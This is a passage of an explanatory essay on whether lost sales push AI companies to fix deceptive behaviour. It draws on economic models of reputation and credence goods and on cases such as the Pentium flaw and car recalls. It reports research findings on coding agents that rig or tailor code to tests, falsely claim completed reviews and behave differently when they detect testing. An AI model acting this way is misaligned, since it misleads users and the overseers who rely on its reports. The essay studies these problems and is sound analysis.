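# Does market pressure make AI companies fix deceptive behaviour?

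## How deceptive behaviour in an AI product could cost its maker sales

Deceptive behaviour in an AI product is any output or action that gives people a false belief about the world, the product's work or the product itself, with or without an intention to deceive. A chatbot that makes up a train time, for example, misleads the traveller, who decides at the end of the month whether to keep paying for it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google depend on such payments. Economists have long asked whether the fear of losing customers leads garages, surgeons and used-car dealers to fix problems with what they sell, and the same question applies to AI companies.

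### Five kinds of behaviour

The best-known kind of deceptive behaviour is the invented fact, or hallucination. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped guide, lists documented cases, including legal briefs that cited non-existent precedents and an airline chatbot that cited a made-up policy on reduced fares for bereaved passengers.

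Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. For example, a user asks a chatbot to comment on the budget for a new restaurant and mentions being sure the restaurant will succeed, and the chatbot praises the budget without pointing out that it leaves out rent. Ordinary tests can miss this behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming mistaken beliefs, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

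Reward hacking is getting a high score on a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents (AI systems that write, run and change software on request) programming exercises whose tests no honest solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180. Each time, it had tailored its code to the exercise's one faulty test.

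An agent can also falsely report that it has completed a task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files small enough for the models to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, there was at least one file for which the agent looked at none of the distinctive lines. The agent claimed that its review was complete in 52.8% of those runs and did not mention the gap in a further 27.5%.

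Finally, a model may behave well only when it detects signs that it is being tested. For example, an agent might request permission before deleting anything in a trial run, then stop doing so once those signs disappear. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than before, though they caution that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to deployment.

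None of these behaviours requires the model to intend to deceive. A model that learned to produce plausible text will sometimes produce a plausible falsehood. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming as a mismatch between the agent's final message and the record of its actions, whatever the cause. Behaving differently when tested comes closest to planning, since the model has to register that it is being tested, but a learned habit triggered by certain cues would be enough to produce it.

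Deceptive behaviour in an AI product is more likely to reduce its maker's sales if someone discovers it. Deception is visible if buyers or testers discover it in ordinary use or testing, and hidden if they do not.

### From a false report to a repair

Before a customer's bad experience can lead to a better product, five things have to happen in order:

1. The behaviour harms a buyer.
2. The buyer notices.
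3. The buyer traces the harm to the product.
4. The buyer can withhold money or switch.
5. The firm removes the cause and not only the symptom.

Market pressure leads to a repair only if every step in the chain happens. If each step happened four times out of five, independently of the others, only about a third of harms would lead to a repair.

Suppose a developer at a retailer asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in the invoicing software. The software has automated tests, which run the code and compare the result with an expected one. One test expects a total of €108.50, but the code returns €108.00. The agent fails to find the fault, changes the expected figure to €108.00, reruns the tests and reports that they all pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "test-oracle tampering", which means changing the tests or expected outputs used to judge the work.

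The example is realistic, though probably not the most common form of cheating. None of the 55 cheats by Claude models in Ghosh's main study left an edited test behind. In a pilot with a much smaller model, 9 of 12 runs under one set of instructions left one, and the agent admitted the edit each time. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real sessions, describes agents that reasoned they should not disable tests and then disabled them without telling the user.

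The retailer is harmed when the developer accepts the report and wrong invoices go out. Most documented harm is milder. From 20,574 real sessions, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against an agent, and judged that 90.5% of these did no harm beyond extra effort and lost trust. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied cases where a user challenged a false claim and the agent conceded. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of the agent's recorded working time (median 5.6 minutes), not counting the developer's own time between messages. Both studies include only problems that developers caught, so they miss any false report that did damage without being noticed.

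The deception is hard to notice when the agent reports "All tests pass", because that is what the developer hoped to read and it is in a sense true. To find the trick, the developer must read through the changed lines or wait until the takings come up short. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports against the agents' records and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a far lower figure, 1.8% of sessions in a public collection, but it counts only severe cases, where the agent misled flagrantly or with serious consequences. The two figures are compatible if most false claims are minor.

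Agents seldom correct themselves unprompted. Among the episodes that Tang and colleagues could see ended in a fix, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3% and after the developer objected in 91%. But the truth may be easy to get. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5 and the larger Opus 5.5 disclosed none of their 52 cheats while they worked, but disclosed all of them when asked afterwards for a final report to the user.

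Customers who notice a failure may still be unable to trace it to the AI agent. If wrong invoices surface three months after a developer approved the agent's change, the fault may lie with the agent, the developer, or a colleague who has edited the file since. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause from the log in 48% of the episodes in which an agent misreported its work, even though somebody had already spotted the failure in each one. That figure is rough, because an AI judge assigned the causes and matched human experts on them only 72% of the time. A developer who was present also knows things that the log doesn't record.

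Cancelling a subscription is easy, but finding an honest replacement is harder because rival products also mislead users. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user ranged from 59% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Switching could therefore get a customer a more honest product, but not one that never misleads. The maker may also lose no sales, because the customer could switch to another of its models. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of Ghosh's impossible tasks, compared with 2.8% for its Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for its Haiku 5.5, and a customer who left one of these models for another would still be paying Anthropic.

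When the complaint reaches the provider (the company that trains the model), the provider's quickest fix is to bar agents from editing test files. The agent in the invoicing case would then stop editing tests, but it could add a line that returns €108.50 whenever the test's particular order comes up, and the invoices would still be wrong. Sonnet 5.5 used this kind of cheat in Ghosh's exercises, even though the rules there allowed it to edit the tests.

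The cause probably lies in training. Tang and colleagues suggest that current training may reward working code and the appearance of completion because honest reporting is harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. A provider that trains on customers' approval could get the same result while believing it had dealt with their complaints.

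The sessions that Tang and colleagues studied offer weak evidence that firms repair easily seen faults first. Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns per user turn fell, while misreported work made up a growing share of those that remained. Because the total was shrinking, the growing share does not necessarily mean there were more false reports. The trend is also no longer statistically significant when agents in code editors and agents on the command line are analysed separately.

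### Goods that buyers cannot judge

How often deceptive behaviour costs an AI company sales depends on what buyers can find out, and when. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods whose quality buyers can judge before paying, such as clothes, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality they learn only through use. AI products are often experience goods. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) observes that users often cannot tell whether a system is broadly reliable before they commit to it.

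A simplified version of the market model in that paper shows what follows. Let a buyer gain *u*<sub>H</sub> from a good system, get *u*<sub>L</sub> (a negative number) from a bad one, and pay the price *p* either way. If the buyer puts probability μ on the system being good, buying makes sense when

μ*u*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − μ)*u*<sub>L</sub> > *p*.

With a gain of 100, a loss of 50 and a price of 20, μ must exceed about 47% for the product to be worth buying. A developer who catches the agent altering a test will lower μ, and will stop paying if it falls below that threshold. An experience good therefore breaks the second link only for the first sale. After that, market pressure can work if the seller needs the customer to buy again.

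A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, so nothing causes μ to fall. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) notes that economists use the term in two ways. In one, buyers can see how they fared but not whether they got what they needed. For example, a car owner can see that the car runs again, but not whether it needed such an expensive repair. In the other, buyers cannot easily find out what they got at all, as with organic food. The paper lists the provision of software among its prime examples of credence goods.

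Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, begin with the folk advice to ask a mechanic who replaces a part to leave the old one in the trunk, because otherwise he could bill for a replacement he never made. A coding agent can similarly report results from tests it has rigged, and a developer can check for this by reading the changed lines. Buyers who can't read code can't detect the deception, so it can't lead them to stop buying the product.

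One product can be an experience good in some respects and a credence good in others. A developer soon learns whether an agent is fast and whether its code runs, but can't easily tell whether it opened every file in a security review. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file. The buyer of such a review may never learn of the missed defect, or may learn of it only when an attacker exploits it.

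An externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, breaks the first link instead. Suppose the rounding fault ran the other way and the invoices overcharged shoppers by fifty cents. The retailer that bought the agent would have lost nothing. The shoppers might notice and even work out what happened, but they would have no subscription to cancel. They could put pressure on the provider only through the retailer, if enough of them complained or shopped elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues argue that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is sexual imagery made without the consent of the person it shows, who is not the customer.

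### Three sorts of buyer

Consumers can quickly stop using a chatbot, but each sees very little of its behaviour. If severe overselling occurs in 1.8% of sessions, a person with ten sessions has about a one-in-six chance of encountering it at least once. A business with a thousand sessions should expect about eighteen cases, and it may have engineers who can recognise them. The provider sees the most. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026 that covered 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions, or about four sessions per user. The 1.8% rate may well not carry over to a different product, but if it did, the sample would contain about 234,000 severe cases, and most users would have encountered none.

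Businesses may also keep buying a product that deceives its users. The manager who signs the contract is often not the developer whom the agent misled, and switching a whole staff to another tool is inconvenient.

A deploying firm buys a provider's model and builds it into a product or service, as the airline did with its chatbot. It hears complaints from its own customers and can put pressure on the provider by switching models, so it may be the buyer with the most influence. But the people misled deal with the deploying firm rather than the company that trained the model. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility for a harm is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. The passenger given the wrong fare may therefore blame the airline and never learn whose model it used.

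People who would accept most of this disagree about how much market pressure changes what companies do. Some think lost sales are enough, because customers will not adopt what they cannot trust. (The French and British ministers who wrote a foreword to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) agreed that "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety", but they also called for collective action on the risks.) Critics reply that buyers reward the appearance of honesty, so firms remove the deception people can see and leave the rest. Others worry less about customers than about competitors, and argue that rivalry takes time, money and computing power away from safety testing (checks for harmful or deceptive behaviour before and after a model's release). And some hold that markets discipline sellers only when backed by law. In a laboratory market with 936 participants,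 Dulleck and colleagues found that making sellers liable for inadequate quality had a large effect, while letting them build a reputation had little.

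## The view that lost sales will make firms fix deceptive AI

The simplest reason to expect AI companies to fix deceptive behaviour is that it makes their products worse. A retailer buys a coding agent to get working software, and an agent that fakes a passed test has not supplied it. Most people who trust the market to fix the problem start from a similar idea, but they differ on whether the pressure comes from customers' tastes, the caution of organisations trying out a new tool, the engineering habit of patching faults, or the public and its governments.

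### Customers who pay for reliability

The argument fits Anthropic better than most companies. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that Anthropic's stance on safety was helping it win over big business, and that many firms preferred its Claude models to OpenAI's. Safety may explain only part of that preference, since a firm might choose Claude because it writes good code. Customers who do value Anthropic's stance on safety also won't necessarily leave over a faked test.

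Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also describes safety as a commercial burden. Fortune (2026) reported a podcast interview in which he said the company was under great commercial pressure and that its staff "make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff". The two reports are compatible if some safety work attracts customers and some only costs money.

Some critics of the AI companies also think that more trustworthy products would sell better. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the main barrier to wider use of AI is that people don't trust it, according to the record at openparliament.ca. He blamed the companies for building one system to do everything, and recommended tools that developers build and test for a single purpose. If he is right, the companies are already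 losing sales because of distrust and have not yet responded as he recommends.

Businesses that buy agents probably have the most to lose. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *ceselder's Shortform*, called alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend) probably the biggest obstacle to selling agents that use tools. The commenter expected the largest revenues to come from agents that automate office work, but gave no sales figures. An employer gains nothing from an agent that is fun to talk to, but has good reason to avoid one that leaks personal data or fits its code to the expected test results, as Sonnet 5.5 did in Ghosh's exercises. Businesses are also better placed than consumers to notice such faults.

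A more ambitious version of the argument is about the values AI systems will have once developers know how to instil them. Companies that ignore what customers want tend to lose them to competitors, so customers and regulators may shape how AI systems behave far more than a few executives' personal morals do. The honesty of future AI would then depend on how much honesty people demand. But this assumes that developers can instil the values they choose, which is doubtful while they can't reliably stop their agents from faking tests. The argument is also weaker if training costs leave only two or three sellers, because dissatisfied customers would have few alternatives.

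### Safety work that pays for itself

Safety work can make an AI system slower, more expensive or later to market, which people in the field call an alignment tax. An alignment windfall, by contrast, is work that helps keep AI systems safe in the long run and also raises the company's profit soon, say within a year. Companies have a financial reason to do such work, so people who want safer AI can help by finding more of it.

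Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good example. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The ratings cost money, but a chatbot that follows instructions sells better than one that ignores them. A research assistant for scientists is another example. Its customers' reputations depend on the claims they take from it, so breaking each task into steps they can check makes the product both better and more truthful. *AI safety needs startups* urges founders to build safety into products that customers come to rely on, without waiting for governments or the largest AI companies to act.

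How much market pressure improves safety depends on what paying customers, or the people rating the AI's answers, can see. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback made AI systems more convincing without making them more accurate. The experiment used the same general method that makes chatbots saleable.

In the LessWrong discussion, another participant doubted that the windfalls extend to the most important research. This participant thought that understanding what goes on inside a model, or preventing it from scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), was unlikely to make a product more profitable, and that a company would earn more by spending the money on making the model cheaper, better or more engaging. The first participant granted that a breakthrough in performance or cost would usually be worth more than one in alignment, but argued that so much effort has already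 gone into performance and cost that further gains are hard to find, while alignment still has easy ones. On that reasoning, a company might get more from spending its next million on alignment even though alignment matters less to its sales overall, especially if it is too small to train the largest models. Both sides were guessing at the returns, which could easily differ between a fix for faked tests and a method for detecting scheming.

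### Proof before adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a company with no interest in safety has to get its products through its customers' trials. They expect organisations to let an AI system make consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably where less is at stake. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

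They also predict that market forces will be the main reason people keep control of AI at work, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Businesses would want to audit and monitor the systems and limit what they can access, and a growing share of human jobs would consist of this work. A provider could therefore satisfy a customer by supplying either a more honest agent or one whose dishonesty the customer's other precautions will contain.

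Narayanan and Kapoor consider a system that behaves well during evaluation and early use, then turns harmful once it has enough power. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test powerful models for it, and better AI also makes it easier to detect. Developers can also examine the inside of their own models. If these methods fail, financial controls and safety rules outside the model still limit the damage.

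Low-stakes trials can miss faults that appear only when the stakes are high, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A product that can't make this distinction may still pass its tests and fail in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that physicians already suspected. Narayanan and Kapoor give such failures as one reason why adoption is slow where errors are dangerous, but hospitals had adopted this tool, and its false alerts were overwhelming physicians.

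They say market forces will be an adequate incentive "in many cases" and that regulation should fill the gaps. Consumers find it hard to judge a product's safety, so without regulation firms have often competed by neglecting it. They see self-driving cars as a case where the safer companies did better, whereas social media companies have arguably neglected safety without suffering for it, because it is so hard to show that a feed of posts caused a particular harm. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A coding agent that breaks the build is more like transport, while a chatbot that has flattered someone for a year into a bad decision is surely more like social media.

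### Patching faults as they appear

In *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker denies that alignment is a separate task, writing that "an aligned AI is simply a capable one." He compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aircraft crash. If metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, the authorities require engine inspections, and engineers also test in advance and build in redundancy. He expects AI to improve in the same piecemeal way, since the techniques that make a model more capable also align it.

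Decker's claim that honesty comes with capability is not an argument about lost sales, but if it were true, companies competing to sell the most capable model would make honest models whether or not anyone asked for them. The evidence so far is against such a close link. The warm models that Bengio and colleagues describe became less reliable without scoring worse on benchmarks, and in Ghosh's study Sonnet 5.5 cheated far more often than the smaller Haiku 5.5.

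His analogy also has features that AI may lack. Plane crashes make the news, and investigators can usually establish the cause. The inspections in his example are compulsory, so even there, repairs don't depend only on passengers' choices. He also doesn't think competition helps, because he says only a company with market power can delay a release while it patches a problem.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that OpenAI's models became dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, observed what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and were responding to a book that claims humanity will get only one try at aligning an AI more intelligent than people. They reply that AI systems will pass through many intermediate stages, which would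 leave people time to notice problems and correct them. They compare systems at these stages to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world.

That is probably the best evidence that commercial use leads to repairs, at least of faults that users can see, since whether a model follows instructions is one of the first things a customer notices. Barnett and colleagues also object to speculation about faults that nobody has seen. They argue that a coworker who brings cookies to the office could be a poisoner, but it would be silly to think so without specific evidence. This is a fair reply to the claim that today's chatbots are secretly plotting murder. It has less force against concerns about everyday deceptive behaviour, for which there is specific evidence, such as the false work reports that Yang and colleagues found.

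### When a good name is worth more than cheating

Nobody has yet said how much market pressure is enough to make firms fix deceptive AI, but economists have a way to work this out. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep its promises about quality if no court could enforce them. They assumed that managers want only wealth and place no value on honesty. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they pay, but if the firm sells any of them a poor product at the price of a good one, they all know by the next period and stop buying from it.

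Even with such well-informed buyers, the threat of lost sales can fail to keep a firm honest. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest firm has no future profit to lose, and it can gain by cheating once. Buyers who understand this will refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality. The threat works only if the price stays far enough above cost that the firm's future profit is worth more than the one-time gain. Klein and Leffler compare this extra payment to "protection money" that consumers pay to get what the firm promised.

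The following illustration is simpler than their model in most respects, but it allows for deception that buyers may not discover. Suppose a firm earns a margin *m* in each period, and can save an amount *s* by leaving a deceptive flaw in its product. At the end of the period there is a chance *q* that the market finds out, and the firm then loses all later profit. The discount factor *d* is the value today of one euro in the next period. The later profit is therefore worth

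*dm* + *d*²*m* + *d*³*m* + … = *dm*/(1 − *d*).

By leaving the flaw for one period, the firm gains *s* and runs a risk *q* of losing that sum. Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving, which means

*q* ≥ *s*(1 − *d*)/(*md*).

The same threshold applies to a firm that plans to leave the flaw in place until someone finds it. The table uses invented figures, with a margin of 10 and a saving of 5. The last two rows each change one further assumption.

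| Illustrative case | Later profit at risk, in today's value | Lowest chance of discovery at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| Patient firm (*d* = 0.9) | 90 | 5.6% |
| Short horizon (*d* = 0.5) | 10 | 50% |
| Patient firm that would lose only a tenth of its later profit | 9 | 56% |
| Patient firm whose profit grows by 5% each period | 172 | 2.9% |

A patient firm with a lot to lose will fix a flaw even if the market has only a one-in-eighteen chance of discovering it. This is the strongest form of the argument from lost sales, because it doesn't require customers to be watchful or managers to be virtuous. The chance of discovery also applies to the market as a whole, not to each customer, so a provider with millions of users might expect to be exposed over a flaw that most of them never encounter, provided that someone recognises it and the others hear about it.

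The same calculation favours deception when it is hidden. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the patient firm would need a margin of about 56, instead of 10, for honesty to be more profitable. Klein and Leffler note that the temptation to cheat grows if buyers communicate poorly, forget, or are continually replaced by new buyers who haven't heard about the cheating. They add that if buyers can't tell which firm made a product, the whole industry loses sales. If an airline's chatbot misleads a passenger, the passenger may become warier of chatbots in general, and the model's provider will then bear only a small part of the lost sales.

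The third row allows for customers who stay or switch to another model from the same company. If a firm would lose only a twentieth of its later profit, honesty would not be more profitable on these figures, even if discovery were certain.

A company may put little weight on next year's profit, even if its managers aren't greedy, because it expects a rival's new model to take its customers. Klein and Leffler consider the extreme case, in which everyone knows when a firm will stop trading. The firm will cheat in its last period because it has no later sales to protect. Buyers foresee this and won't pay for quality in that period, so the firm has no later sales of quality goods to protect in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Reputation can still deter cheating if nobody knows when the firm will stop trading. But a company that believed one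 coming model would decide which firm won the market might act as though its last period were near, since later subscriptions would hardly matter to it.

Growth strengthens a firm's incentive to fix deceptive behaviour, because a firm that expects more customers next year has more to lose. A firm that is losing money now can have as strong an incentive as a profitable one if it trusts its forecasts of future profit. Fortune describes Anthropic and its competitors as under pressure to become profitable eventually. Klein and Leffler add that money a firm can't recover acts as collateral. Their examples are shop signs and logos, but the cost of training a model would count too if the company can earn it back only by selling access.

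The model assumes that the firm knows what it is selling and could supply the better version at a known price. An AI company may not know whether its AI deceives people in situations no one has tested, or how to stop it. The prospect of lost sales then gives the company a reason to pay for research, but the research may fail.

### Harm to people who are not customers

The calculation leaves out people who don't buy the product. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who has written a free-market textbook, bases an objection on this gap, starting with the example of a noisy bakery. Customers might all prefer quieter bakeries, but one purchase doesn't noticeably change the noise, so each buys the cheaper loaf and the bakery that spends nothing on soundproofing does well.

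A few neighbours can bargain with a baker, and a city government can deal with smoke. Controlling pollution that crosses borders requires agreement between countries, and politicians tend to neglect harm that arrives after they have left office. Disagreement about whether the harm is real makes the problem worse. The essay treats the risk that AI will destroy humanity as the hardest case, because the harm is global, delayed, disputed and hard for politicians to understand, while the profits are immediate. Even if everyone at the AI companies saw the danger, each firm would fear that a rival would overtake it if it slowed down. The economist is worried enough to suggest letting AI companies collude to slow the race, but admits that this could make them dangerously powerful.

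Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, had already offered a possible answer in *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), though he did not present it as one. He addresses companies that hope to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. He tells them that the main limit on releasing it may be their ability to show that it is safe. People who will never buy the product can still vote, protest, write newspaper articles or work for the company. He asks whether a board would approve a release while the press was reporting that many experts expected the system to start hurting people. If the board would refuse, the firm loses revenue because of a danger to outsiders.

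He bases this on the first months of covid. In February 2020 he despaired that society was paying no attention, and a few weeks later America was in lockdown. He expects the response to AI to be clumsy too, and thinks this strengthens his case, because a frightened public might block even a safe system unless its maker could show an unambiguous solution. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he adds that companies could provide reassurance by letting independent auditors assess powerful models and withholding any that had dangerous capabilities and failed the safety checks.

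This claim differs from the one about customers' tastes, though readers of Aschenbrenner's post at first confused the two. In the comments on *Want to win the AGI race?*, one reader objected that commercial incentives reward systems that merely appear to do what users want. Another replied that Aschenbrenner was also counting on governments, the media and industry standards, which might use better tests than an ordinary consumer could. A third put the chance that alignment would become the binding constraint at about 50/50. Aschenbrenner can accept that figure, since he says in a note that even a 50% chance of such a barrier would make alignment enormously valuable to a company. A reader of his post on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that safety would then be just another thing a company needs to release a powerful system.

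A valuable solution may still not arrive in time. In a companion post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner estimated that about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 people were working on how to align systems too capable for humans to supervise. He thought the company would gladly have hired more, but that few good researchers worked on the problem. His figures date from 2023, but they show that the large reward for solving alignment had not by then attracted a comparable effort. He also wondered whether companies would keep successful techniques secret if they became a competitive advantage. If so, the incentive that led a firm to find a solution would also lead it to withhold that solution from others.

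His reply to the economist works best for dangers that frighten people. The public must know about the risk, and they or their auditors must be able to tell which systems carry it. A model that might help someone build a weapon could well provoke the reaction he describes. If a faulty invoicing system overcharges shoppers by fifty cents, they are outsiders too, but nobody is likely to protest on their behalf, and a government may never hear of them.

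## What happened when earlier products failed

By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, a firm's honesty depends on how likely the market is to discover a fault and how much the firm then loses. Nobody has good figures for either in the case of deceptive AI, but chipmakers, carmakers, airlines and cigarette companies have sold faulty products, and some of them hid the faults. Customers forced the repair in a few of these cases, but more often a court or a regulator did.

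### Faults that anyone could check

In June 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed his new computer was getting some divisions wrong. He spent months ruling out other causes before he blamed Intel's Pentium processor, and at the end of October he emailed colleagues about it. Intel had left five entries out of a table the chip used for division. Its engineers had found the mistake earlier that year and planned to correct it in later chips, but the company had not told customers.

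Once the Pentium's division flaw became public, anyone with a spreadsheet could check for it. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give 1.3338, but a faulty Pentium gave 1.3337. Intel said a typical spreadsheet user would get an error once in 27,000 years, and it offered new chips only to people who could show they needed one. IBM, which used Pentiums in its computers but also had a competing processor, said some users could get an error every 24 days. On 12 December, IBM stopped shipping Pentium machines. Eight days later, Intel offered a replacement to anyone who asked, and set aside $475 million to pay for the replacements.

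Some customers had sued by then, but no court or regulator had ordered Intel to replace the chips. Intel corrected the table, and its revenue grew by about 40% the following year. People who trust the market would predict roughly this outcome, but it depended on a company that used Intel's chips in its products and had a reason to embarrass Intel.

Like deceptive behaviour, poor security is a flaw that buyers can't judge before they pay. In the summer and autumn of 2001, two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through web servers that ran Microsoft's software. The consultancy Gartner advised businesses hit by both to look for a different web server, and a popular free one already existed. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. The Windows division stopped most new development for about two months while some 8,500 people looked for security flaws,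 at a cost of roughly $100 million.

Microsoft counted 62 serious security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003 over the same length of time after release. That was a real improvement, but another worm, Blaster, still infected Windows machines in August 2003. The US Federal Trade Commission took action over security only after Gates's memo, and only over Microsoft's claims about a sign-in service. Here too, the pressure came mostly from customers, after attackers had made the fault obvious.

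### What a recall costs a carmaker

Economists have tried to avoid relying on single cases by studying many failures at once. An event study compares how a firm's share price moved in the days around bad news with how it would normally have moved. If investors expect the firm to lose customers or pay fines, the price should fall by about the value of those losses.

The best-known study of this kind, Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), found that carmakers lost an average of 2.48% of their share value in the eleven trading days around a recall, about twelve times the recall's direct cost. If so, investors expected recalls to cost carmakers far more than the repairs, which would give carmakers good reason to prevent defects.

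Two later studies did not confirm this result. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in a paper with the same main title, re-examined the recalls of 1975 to 1981 and dropped any that overlapped, because the effects of recalls close together are hard to separate. This cut the sample from 63 to 29, and the average loss shrank to 0.31%, too small to distinguish from chance. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis by Stephan (2018), found no average effect among 201 recalls of at least 250,000 cars each between 1980 and 2016. Stephan suggests that investors now expect recalls and have already allowed for them in the price, in which case a flat share price wouldn't mean that recalls cost companies little.

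Results outside the car industry are a little different. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 American recalls from 1990 to 2014, reports significant losses around the announcement and brief gains for rivals, which would be expected if some customers switched to them. The losses were no longer significant afterwards.

In *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, Bromiley and Marcus (1989) asked what managers could learn from how share prices react to recalls. They studied 91 large car recalls that the Wall Street Journal had not hinted at beforehand. Share prices fell by 0.64% over the day before and the day of the announcement, then rose by 1.11% on the sixth and seventh trading days afterwards. Bromiley and Marcus acknowledge that the rebound may be an anomaly. When they split the recalls into four periods, they found a significant loss only in 1977–78, when the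 regulator was so active that carmakers recalled more cars than they produced. That result was due to Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy, and Ford, which was in the news over the Pinto, a small car with a dangerous fuel tank.

In about 40% of recalls, the share price did better than normal, so a manager following one recall at a time would have seen no clear pattern. A finance officer at Ford noticed that its shares fell on the day a court acquitted the company in a Pinto case, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss and a dividend cut. He understandably concluded that the stock market was a poor guide.

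Bromiley and Marcus then estimate whether selling a car like the Pinto would pay. Their formula is close to Klein and Leffler's idea:

expected gain = extra income from the defect − (chance of a recall × cost of the recall).

A safer tank would have cost between $11 and $23 a car, and designing it would have delayed the launch by perhaps five to eight months. A firm selling 1.5 million cars without it would still be an estimated $5.3 million to $21.0 million better off after paying the victims, in 1981 dollars, so lawsuits alone would not have deterred the firm. A recall would cost another $33.8 million to $150.8 million. Fixing the tank first is cheaper if the chance of a recall is greater than the firm's gain divided by the cost of the recall.

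| | Recall costs $33.8 million | Recall costs $150.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Defect earns $5.3 million | 16% | 3.5% |
| Defect earns $21.0 million | 62% | 14% |

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much a recall reduces sales. The low estimate assumes that sales drop by 5% for one month, which costs $1 million in profit. The high estimate counts the fall in Pinto sales over the next year and the bonuses Ford paid dealers to keep selling the car, a total of $98 million. Customers' reaction may therefore account for almost two thirds of the penalty or hardly any of it. Even if the high estimate is right, customers were reacting to a recall that the government, the press and consumer groups had pushed for.

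Even a large penalty can be too small to make firms take enough care. In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic (2020) built a model in which buyers treat each recall as a sign that the firm has been careless, and fitted it to makers of transport equipment from 1978 to 2007. He estimates that reputation was worth about 8.3% of a firm's value, too little to stop firms from making far less effort than would have been best for society. He proposes a tax on recalls together with a subsidy for production. But he uses the twelvefold loss from Jarrell and Peltzman. If Hoffer and colleagues are right, reputation is presumably worth less than he estimates and the shortfall in effort is larger.

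Carmakers seem to learn from recalls, however investors react, but someone has to find the defect first. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert followed 27 car brands from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable.

### When an airline crashes

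Airlines ought to be an easy case for market pressure. Nobody can hide a crash, investigators usually establish the cause, and insurance covers most of the direct cost, so a fall in the share price should mostly reflect what investors expect next.

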